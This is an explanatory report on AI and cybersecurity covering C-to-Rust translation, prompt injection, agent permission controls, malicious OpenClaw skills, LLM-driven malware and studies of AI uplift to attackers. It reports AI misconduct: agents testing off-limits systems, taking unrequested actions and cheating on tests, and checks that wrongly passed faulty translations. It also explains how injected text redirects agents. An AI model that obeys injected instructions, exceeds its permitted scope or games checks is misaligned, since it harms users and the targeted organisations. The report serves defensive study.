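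### Why governments want C rewritten in Rust

Porting C programs to Rust is meant to remove vulnerabilities, not just find them. According to *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026), memory errors are still among the most common and damaging sources of vulnerabilities in C programs. Engineers have added defenses for decades. Compilers insert checks that detect some kinds of overwriting, operating systems vary the layout of memory to make attacks harder, and scanners look for typical mistakes. These measures prevent many attacks but don't remove the underlying problem.

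A memory-safe language removes most of it. In 2024 the White House's cyber director encouraged software makers to adopt such languages, and in 2025 the National Security Agency and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, published joint guidance on doing so. Programs written in many of these languages periodically search for unused memory as they run, which can cause delays that a machine controller can't tolerate. Rust avoids this by making most of its memory checks during compilation. It is about as fast as C, and the two can work together in one program, so an owner can replace old code in stages.

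The world has too much C for people to rewrite by hand, so DARPA runs a programme called TRACTOR ("Translating All C to Rust") to develop automatic translators. DARPA hopes for full automation but expects people to make some of the decisions. MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the translators by running the C and Rust versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing their output, error messages, return codes and changes to files. Okhravi and colleagues say that this comparison does not prove the two programs equivalent.

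The laboratory measures safety separately, because Rust lets programmers mark code as `unsafe` to do things the compiler cannot check. A translator could put an entire C program into unsafe code and gain almost no safety. The evaluators count the operations that require `unsafe`, but they can't tell from the count whether each one was necessary. One team's translation included a safe function, but the unsafe wrapper that should have called it did all the work itself.

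Translators also have to decide what to do when the C program has a memory error. An exact translation would preserve the vulnerability, and stopping with an error message would change the program's behaviour. Okhravi and colleagues don't settle which choice is best, but they consider a silent change in behaviour the worst, because the owner might never notice it.

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, a system that uses AI agents to translate interpreters from C to Rust. Interpreters are programs that run other programs, such as the JavaScript in a web page, so they often handle code from strangers. Reboot first strips an interpreter down to a minimal version, which for one JavaScript interpreter could only print a piece of text. Agents translate that version, then restore one feature or a few at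 a time, testing the whole program at each step.

Reboot translated six C interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines into Rust. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours, cost $460 to $1,780, and needed one to eleven short human interventions. For a security test, the researchers put 20 old vulnerabilities back into the JavaScript interpreter before translating it, and the memory errors among them were absent from the Rust version. Most of the translations ran slower than the original C, typically by about 28% to 51%.

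All six translations passed every test the agents had been given, but only 62% to 92% of a separate set the agents had never seen. Removing memory errors is therefore easier than preserving the rest of the program's behavior. Rust also doesn't prevent flaws in a program's logic, however good the translator. If the C version of a shop's software lets strangers cancel each other's orders, a faithful Rust translation will too.

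### Re-testing eleven translators

In November, *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) examined how far the success rates of translators that use language models can be trusted. Of 34 published translators, only one had a check that its developers had tested on translations known to be wrong. For eleven, the developers had released both the original C and the translated Rust in a form that Hassnain could run. Hassnain ran the two versions on new inputs, compared every output, and counted a difference only where the C language defines what the original should do.

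All eleven systems had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, of which 93 produced wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. Most of the others appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. For 81 of these, the released check never compared the original program and its translation on an input that would have revealed the fault.

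One of the accepted programs calculates hexagonal numbers, the numbers of dots in a series of growing hexagonal patterns. The C version uses the formula *n*(2*n* − 1). The Rust version, written by a system called VERT, adds up the first *n* odd numbers, which gives *n*².

| *n* | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| 3 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 |

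According to VERT's records, this translation passed two checks. The first was a fuzzer, but the released command only replays saved inputs, and just two of VERT's 506 benchmark programs came with any. The second was a model checker, which examines every possible input within set limits, but a setup mistake kept it from reaching the comparison. Fixing the mistake would not have revealed the difference between the two formulas, because the limits allowed only 0 and 1 for the C version, and the formulas agree at those values.

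Other checks covered only part of the result. One program for calculating poker odds failed its own test and printed a message about the failure, but then reported normal completion, and the check tested only for that. In another system, the project's own tests would have caught a faulty text function, but the system ran different tests that never called it. The function should add only the first few characters of one text to another, but the Rust version ignores the limit and adds them all. Rust would prevent the extra characters from overwriting memory, but a shop that used the function to print the first four digits of a card number would print the whole number.

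Several of the eleven systems date from 2024, so the defects are not a fair measure of what frontier models would produce. But ACTOR, an agent-based system published in 2026, still had defects in 36 of the 149 translations that Hassnain tested, and it had counted 26 of those 36 as correct. About half of its defects came from differences in how C and Rust parse numbers, such as whether they accept a space before the digits. The true defect counts are probably higher, because the new tests caught between 20% and 91% of the errors Hassnain planted, depending on the system.

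Thorough comparison did work where researchers used it. A system called FLOURINE used a fuzzer to compare the C and Rust versions. Hassnain found six of its translations to be faulty, but FLOURINE's logs show that it had rejected all six. The faulty translations became public because the release included the rejected drafts instead of the versions that had passed.

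## When a model turns text into commands as it runs

A bad decompilation or Rust port does little harm until somebody relies on it, so there is usually time to test it first. An agent's commands often run as soon as it writes them, which leaves no time for testing. Users who tire of approving every step can often turn approval off, and then nobody checks a command before it runs.

Suppose the shop owner asks an agent to read the week's customer messages, list the complaints and mark them as answered. The agent's commands will depend on everything it has read, including the owner's request and text that strangers wrote.

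### Prompt injection

A customer might send an AI agent a message telling it to mark their order as refunded. A human assistant would know that customers can't authorise their own refunds, but the agent may carry out the instruction. This attack is called prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, a web page, a program's manual or a comment in source code, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. The attacker may not need an exploit or programming skill if they can put text where the agent will read it.

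Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A carelessly written program builds a database command by pasting a visitor's text into it. A customer named O'Brien can break such a command by accident. The apostrophe also marks the end of a piece of text, so the database treats "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker does the same thing on purpose. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command first, with a placeholder for the name, and sending the name separately. The database has already interpreted the command when the name arrives, so the name can't change what the command does.

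A model has no equivalent of that gap. It receives the owner's request and the customers' messages as one sequence of tokens, and each prediction depends on the whole sequence. Developers add markers that show where each part came from, and they train models to give the user's instructions priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow the wrong text. Developers also can't train a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because users often want it to follow one, such as when they ask it to install a program as its manual describes.

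Even an agent that rarely fails is at risk when attackers can keep trying. If it resists 99% of injection attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Since nobody can guarantee what a model will decide, many researchers try to restrict the actions it can take. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, most of them on this approach. An attacker gains nothing from an injection if the surrounding system blocks the resulting action. For example, the shop's agent could have permission to read orders but not to issue refunds.

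One such system, the Open Agent Passport, checks each action against a fixed policy before it runs. Its developers report that a strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%. They assume that nobody has tampered with the checking system. Somebody also has to write a good policy, and Rashidi found that none of the mechanisms in the review deals with mistakes in the policy. An owner who forgot to mention that customers must not see each other's orders could easily make a similar omission when writing the policy.

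Lists of forbidden commands are much weaker. The ShellSieve study collected 1,709 such lists from GitHub, had a language model propose workarounds, and ran them in an isolated environment. Depending on the kind of workaround, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists failed. This makes sense because there are usually many ways to write a program that does the same thing, and a list can name only some of them. A list of what the agent may do is safer, although it will sometimes block legitimate work.

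Asking users to approve each action also burdens them. Another group reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. The group proposes holding an agent's changes in a temporary area, where the user can inspect and undo them. Such limits would be useful even without attackers. In a separate study that Rashidi cites, agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%.

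The programs that connect a model to a computer can also have ordinary vulnerabilities. Anthropic has patched two in its coding agent, Claude Code. In older versions, opening an unfamiliar project could run the project's code or leak the user's access keys before the user had said whether to trust the project. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays for demonstrations of software flaws, entrants showed vulnerabilities in the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. The rules gave no credit for merely manipulating a model and required each entry to cross a security boundary during ordinary use. Developers can permanently fix flaws of this kind, but nobody yet knows how to do that for prompt injection.

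It is hard to tell which defence works best because, as Rashidi notes, researchers have almost never compared isolation systems and permission systems on a shared benchmark. The 0% figure is therefore little evidence of how well the Open Agent Passport would stop somebody else's attacks.

### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. Users extend it with "skills", packages that can combine written instructions with code. A skill can use whatever permissions the user has given the agent.

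Criminals quickly began publishing malicious skills. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported in February that the file-scanning service had detected hundreds within a few days. In November the security company Acronis said it had identified more than 575, according to *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026). These posed as utilities and delivered trojans (malware disguised as something useful), information stealers, and programs that use the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* counts at least 1,184 on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. A single account uploaded 677 of them, so the total is better evidence of how easy it was to publish a skill than of how many criminals were involved.

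Only some of these skills relied on prompt injection. The security company Intel 471 describes skills that persuaded users to run something themselves, without exploiting any flaw in OpenClaw. Others hid harmful instructions in their documentation, according to SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills*. In a campaign that Trend Micro studied, the attackers combined the two approaches. The skill manipulated the agent, and a dialogue box then asked the user to enter a password. Acronis's total doesn't show how many skills used each approach.

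Much of this is not new, as the information stealer in Trend Micro's campaign had previously spread through pirated Mac software. But the harmful part of a skill can be a paragraph of ordinary English, which a scanner built to recognise malicious code may miss. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that malicious skills can bypass technical restrictions by exploiting how the agent interprets natural language. A reviewer therefore has to read a skill's manual as carefully as its code to judge whether the skill is safe.

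Attackers also use injections against defenders. An analyst who asks a model to explain malware gives the model text that an attacker wrote. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes FRUITSHELL, malware that contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools, and reports that attackers have used it in real operations.

### Malware that asks a model for its commands

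Malware normally carries its own commands, even if its author wrote them with AI beforehand. A newer kind carries a written description of the task, sends it to a model, and runs whatever commands the model returns.

LAMEHUG is the clearest case from a real attack. In July 2025, Ukrainian government bodies received emails that appeared to come from a ministry official, with the malware attached. CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025) reports that the program sent fixed text descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model available through Hugging Face. The model returned commands for listing details of the computer and gathering the user's documents, and the program sent both the details and the documents to the attackers. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) links the attack,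 with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

The malware always sent the model the same descriptions of a few routine commands, which a programmer could have written in advance. It ran whatever commands the model returned and, unlike an agent, did not check the results and try again. The attackers probably gained little beyond keeping the commands out of the file, where a scanner might have recognised them.

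In August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware, malware that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for restoring them. It used an open-weight OpenAI model to write scripts that searched, copied and encrypted files. ESET had not seen it in any attack. Academic researchers then told the company that the samples closely resembled their own prototype, and NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* confirms that the doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues had built it to show that a model could carry out a complete attack. PromptLock is therefore evidence that the technique can work in a laboratory, but it does not show that criminals had adopted it.

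PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google found in June 2025, was apparently the work of a real attacker but unfinished. Its author wanted it to evade antivirus software by having Google's Gemini model rewrite its source code, every hour in one version. In the samples that Google Threat Intelligence Group examined, the author had disabled the function that would have installed the new code, and the malware showed no ability to compromise a device. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes another example, HONESTCUE, which has Gemini write the code that fetches its next component. HONESTCUE was also probably a test by one person or a small group.

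Some malware gains nothing from calling a model. In *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware*, published in March 2026, Unit 42 examined an information stealer that contacted GPT-3.5 Turbo for four purposes. One was to get the name of an evasion technique, which the malware logged but did not use. Another was to get the number of seconds to pause, which made no practical difference. The malware still logged its AI integration as "100% operational". Unit 42 calls this "AI theater" and points out that the extra traffic makes the malware easier to notice. The stealer was set to send its data to an address on the computer it was running on, so it may never have been meant for real use.

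The second sample that Unit 42 examined did act on the model's answer. It described the computer to GPT-4, asked whether it was safe to continue, and installed further malware only if the answer was yes. Malware authors usually make this decision with fixed lists of security products to avoid. Leaving the decision to a model keeps the list out of the file, so defenders can't see which products the authors want to avoid. It also makes the malware harder for its authors to predict. In one log, the model declined because it had too little information.

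In two discoveries from 2026, the model does considerably more. One is PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones that the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) analyses. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and the model replies with where to tap or swipe. Its operators can supply different goals instead of programming each task separately. Google has disabled the accounts and other resources behind it, and found no apps containing it in its official store.

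CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program described in Fetterman's *The Closed Quorum* (2026), is designed to go further by letting AI models direct it. Attackers normally direct malware from their own servers, which is called command and control. CLOSEDQUORUM instead consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action, and it can carry on if one of them is unavailable, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). If this worked reliably, attackers would need less knowledge of what to do inside a network, as well as less skill at writing code. But Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed its use in a real attack, and the public sample contains only dummy access keys.

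### What the approach gives away

Code that a model writes on the spot can differ from one machine to the next, so a scanner that compares files with known malware may miss it. But the malware has to carry its written request to the model and usually an access key, and both are easy to search for. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a search through a year of files on VirusTotal that found more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys. Most came from harmless software whose developers had leaked a key, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, so a key alone is weak evidence of malware. Searching for the written requests as well led the researchers to MalTerminal, possibly the earliest malware of this kind. Cisco's security group Talos, which found CLOSEDQUORUM, has since released a toolkit for such searches,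 described in Fetterman's *Introducing CAIRN* (2026).

The attackers also depend on the model's provider, which can cut malware like LAMEHUG off from its source of commands by revoking its key. This weakness matters less for newer designs. PROMPTSPY's operators can replace its keys remotely, and up to four companies would have to act to cut off CLOSEDQUORUM. In *When command and control moves into model APIs*, an adviser's commentary on the Talos finding, Neely (2026) argues that a provider's rules matter only if it can recognise misuse and stop it quickly. Misuse can be difficult to recognise from a single request. HONESTCUE's requests looked like ordinary programming questions, and Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks people would be unlikely to consider them malicious without knowing where they came from.

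The malware still has to search files, send data out or encrypt something, whatever its code looks like, and security software can watch for that behaviour. SecurityWeek reports that when Unit 42 looked again in August 2026, existing methods caught every AI-linked sample. Those methods included running a suspicious file in an isolated environment and observing what it does. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) adds that only 12 of its 405 samples had appeared on computers running protection software from Palo Alto Networks. That company owns Unit 42 and sells the software, and a collection of known samples can't include malware that nobody has detected. Even so, the results give little reason to think that calling a model makes malware undetectable.

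Attackers who ran a model on the victim's own computer would not need a provider, so no provider would have records of their use. In March, Unit 42 knew of no real attack in which a local model ran the operation. It said that attackers still had great difficulty installing a model on a target machine or packing it into malware. PromptLock's model has about 20 billion parameters and takes up more than ten gigabytes, which would make it conspicuous on an office computer.

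Attackers can also use AI tools already installed on the victim's machine. QUIETVAULT steals login tokens for software projects, then uses those tools to look for more secrets. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists it among the malware it has observed in operations. A program like this needs no model or access key of its own, but it still contains the written request it gives the AI tools, which defenders can search for.

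## Whether AI lets unskilled people carry out attacks: controlled studies

The author of CLOSEDQUORUM apparently wanted AI models to supply the judgement that an intruder needs inside a network. A malware sample can't show whether an unskilled person would get any further with such help. Researchers can test this more directly by giving people the same exercise with and without AI and comparing how often they succeed. They call the difference uplift:

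uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI.

If 30% of novices complete an exercise with AI and 10% complete it without, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Some studies also measure how much faster people finish. The result depends on the exercise as well as the AI. If an exercise is so hard that nobody finishes it, the uplift is zero, even if the AI helped people get much closer.

The study also has to assign access to the AI at random. If participants chose for themselves, the most motivated might choose the AI, and the comparison would partly measure motivation.

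### RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, commissioned from the American research institute RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people below expert level, some novices and others with technical experience, attempted a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants break into a practice system to find a hidden string. Half worked with AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half worked without.

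Three of the challenges were complete attack chains, which required participants to finish a sequence of steps. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither these speed differences nor most of the estimates of AI's effect on chain completion were statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced them.

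A calculation shows why a gain of 18 points can be so uncertain. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of people. If 157 people split evenly by skill and by access to AI, each of the four groups has about 40. With 40 people per group and success rates near 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/40 + 0.25/40), or about 22 points. A measured gain of 18 points would then be compatible with anything from a loss of 4 to a gain of 40.

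A study of that size could also easily miss a real effect. If AI added 18 points, the result would be statistically significant only a little more than one time in three, and raising that to four times in five would take about 120 people per group. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even weaker because it subtracts one uncertain difference from another. In the same illustration, the margin of error grows to about 31 points, while the two gains differed by 13. RAND's evidence that novices benefit more is therefore only suggestive, as Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge.

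Scoring only complete attacks also hides some effects. Suppose an attack has five steps and, without AI, half of the people who reach each step get past it, so about 3% finish. If AI raises the rate at every step to 60%, about 8% finish. That more than doubles the number of successful attackers, but a five-point increase would be too small to distinguish from chance in a trial like RAND's. The researchers recommend focusing future measurements on the bottlenecks, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

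RAND did look at individual steps, and novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave beginners some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, rather than making them better at every part of the attack. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes a similar experience for one undergraduate, who had worked with computer systems for about six years but had never tried hacking. Over almost a year, the student attempted practice challenges with an AI agent, which helped mainly by giving an overview and a structure to follow. This is a single case without a control group, and the student is one of the paper's two authors.

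Early encouragement from AI may matter more outside a trial than in one. Most of the young people in the National Crime Agency's study of traffic-flooding attacks did not go on to more serious offences. If AI stops beginners from giving up, more of them may progress that far. Trials can't measure this effect well because participants have already agreed to spend hours on the problem. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

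Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the help people got from models with safeguards on, and a model that refused less often might have helped them more.

### From chatbots to agents

RAND's results were out of date soon after it published them. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to the coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. In the earlier trial, people with a chatbot's help had spent up to eight hours on the harder challenges and almost always failed.

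The researchers wrote plain prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is an inference, since no novices took part in the second study, but a novice wouldn't need to do much. Sampling noise is also a much smaller worry when the result moves from almost no successes to success on every challenge. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by finding and using progress that a different model had left on the target system, which makes the time and cost figures slightly less reliable.

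The later study used newer models and an agent instead of a chatbot. A novice with a chatbot has to copy each suggested command, run it, work out which part of the output matters and describe it in the next message. Someone who doesn't understand the output may report the wrong part, and the model's next suggestion will then be wrong too. An agent reads the output itself, so the user doesn't have to understand it.

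The models themselves also improved quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 AISI estimate that models' time horizon on security tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate uses an 80% reliability threshold, whereas METR uses 50%. At that rate, the time horizon would have more than tripled between August 2025, the date of RAND's chatbots, and April 2026. But RAND did not test the old models as agents or the new ones as chatbots, so these two studies don't show how much the newer models and the switch to agents each contributed.

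Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, report that players describe a similar sudden improvement in January and February 2026. They link it more to models that could process a whole challenge together with a long record of tool output than to any single release. The group also built an agent that solved 20 challenges from a beginners' contest in under ten minutes, after the organisers had said that language models were not much help. At another event, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three involved a very large file that the organisers had to hand out physically, a game on a real console, and winning over the organisers in person.

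Capture-the-flag exercises have become a poor measure of the best models, and they never closely resembled real attacks. Each has a definite solution, and finding a hidden string confirms success. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defenders' monitoring as reasons for the institute to build larger simulations. Evaluators also have to check how a model got its answer, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

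### Experienced testers with and without an agent

A penetration tester breaks into an organisation's systems with its permission and reports the weaknesses. The work is more open-ended than a capture-the-flag challenge, because the tester has to decide where to look, when the evidence for a weakness is good enough, and which systems are off limits. *Beyond Automation*, a November study by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), compared 40 people doing this work on identical copies of a practice network.

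The researchers matched the participants in 20 pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours. The agent was Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused authorised security work. Experts scored each confirmed finding from 1 point, for information without demonstrated harm, to 8, for complete control of a system.

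| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Made a finding inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Tested systems that were off limits | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

This study had only a quarter as many participants as RAND's, but its main results are much clearer. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both the higher score and more findings. If AI made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and a split at least that lopsided in either direction would happen about four times in 10,000. Matching reduced the variation between people, and the points system gave credit for partial progress, so the comparison could detect improvements that a count of completed attacks would miss. The effect also seems to have been large.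 With AI, 65% of participants reached the internal network, compared with 15% without it. That difference of 50 percentage points is well above zero even with a margin of error of about 26 points.

AI seems to have helped mainly by getting more people into the internal network. Among participants who got in, those without AI had findings on an average of 8.00 systems across the whole network, and those with AI on 7.77. Good testers were also still valuable without AI. One of them got the best score in the study, and the group without AI made 16 distinct findings that nobody in the AI group made, 11 of them rated high or critical.

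Yu and colleagues also ran the same agent once without a person directing it. It scored 76, more than the average participant with AI, and made 22 findings, but it never got into the internal network. The 20 participants intervened 1,131 times in total, nearly half the time to tell their agents what to do next. The largest share of interventions came after a first break-in, when participants were trying to get further. The single run could have been unlucky, but it suggests that with this model, human direction mattered most after the first break-in, the stage a novice would know least about.

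These findings concern people with experience, so the study doesn't show whether a beginner could give useful directions. It also used a different model and a less clearly defined task than RAND's second study, in which an agent needed almost no direction.

Participants with AI also made 505 recorded attempts outside the permitted systems, compared with eight by participants without it. Four people made 87% of those attempts, but even excluding them and their matched partners, 11 of 16 participants with AI strayed outside the permitted systems, compared with two of 16 without it. This is a serious fault for a professional, because testing the wrong system can disrupt a business or break the law. Criminals don't work within permitted limits, but an agent that accesses systems its user didn't mean to target may attract attention.

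### AISI's cyber ranges

Human direction mattered much less in AISI's latest tests, which use cyber ranges (simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks). According to AISI, these tests start after the attacker has gained some access to the network and measure whether a model can complete the rest of the attack alone.

Early in 2026 there was good reason to doubt that any model could carry out a long attack on its own. TechInformed quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026 as saying that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. Researchers had seen agents lose track of what they had done and fail to recover from simple errors. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed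 22 steps on average, according to AISI, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
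| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The figures for GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. GPT-6 Astra has 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far, and AISI published the results on December 1. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that its builders did not deliberately leave a way through. The models therefore had to find weaknesses AISI didn't know about. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the network took five months to design, build and secure,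 with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but there is still some doubt about its reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. A bigger uncertainty is that all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they are weak evidence of how the model would do on a different one.

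The conditions favoured the models in three ways. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public could get the released versions to do. No security team was watching the network. And a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists this extra access among the reasons not to assume that the public version could break into a real company. The error also makes it hard to know how often the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

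AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy mainly tests the second ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results on the first, from tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Finding a way through one company's network may be easier than breaking a specific, heavily studied product, because the attacker can use any weakness in the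 network.

A range test has no human participants, but it still provides evidence about uplift. When the agent does all the work, a person's success rate with AI is close to the agent's own. Someone who could never have broken into Zero Energy alone would go from no chance of success to nearly the agent's success rate, while an expert who could already do it would mostly save time. In Yu and colleagues' study, by contrast, the agent needed an experienced person to get it into the internal network.

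The novice would still need a capable model that will help. The most obvious source is open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July, AISI found that the best of them performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra could be available by mid-2027. However, AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the sharper gains that began with Mythos Preview. Price is unlikely to stop many people. The Decoder reports that a long run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although a run may not result in a successful attack.

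### What changes when somebody is watching

In an ordinary cyber range, an intruder can set off alarms without consequence. In a real company, a single alarm may lead someone to disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen password. Suppose each of the 32 steps in an attack like The Last Ones carried a 5% chance of an alarm that ended it. A model that could perform every step perfectly would finish only 0.95³², or about 19%, of its attacks. With a 1% chance per step, it would finish about 72%. The 5% and 1% figures are invented, and AISI's results can't show which is more realistic, because its tests gave models no reason to avoid alarms. A model told that alarms mattered might also choose a slower and less conspicuous route.

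Failure on an undefended range is therefore stronger evidence than success. A model that fails without defenders present is unlikely to do better against them, so GPT-5.6 Sol's results are some reassurance about that model, at least with the amount of computing it had. AISI has found that more computing raises the measured capability of agents. Success shows that the technical work is no longer the obstacle, but not how much defenders would have hindered the attack.

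For some organisations, they would not have mattered much. A small business like the order-page shop probably has no security team, and its network is likely to be less carefully designed than Zero Energy. A five-hour overnight attack could also finish before anyone reads the alerts. And a criminal who doesn't mind which company gets hit can try many. If each attempt has a 19% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting into at least one of ten companies is about 88%.

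Evidence about models on better-protected networks is limited. *AI attacker blocked by microsegmentation in Anthropic test* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation in which a frontier model took control of a deliberately exposed machine but could not get any further. The network used microsegmentation, which lets each machine communicate only with the few others it needs. The account covers a single test and comes from Zero Networks, which sells this kind of protection. Still, it suggests that a barrier can stop a model even if nobody notices the attack.

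Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real outside systems during security evaluations, without anyone intending it and mostly by basic means (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Their abilities clearly work on some real targets, though probably on the weaker ones first. This fits the National Cyber Security Centre's report in November that the "marked rise" in criminals' AI-assisted attacks involved no new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

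The ranges also leave out most of what an attacker needs besides technical skill, such as initial access, untraceable servers and a way to get paid. RAND's capture-the-flag challenges omit most of this too. An agent may be able to help with some of it, but a high score on a range is not evidence that it can.

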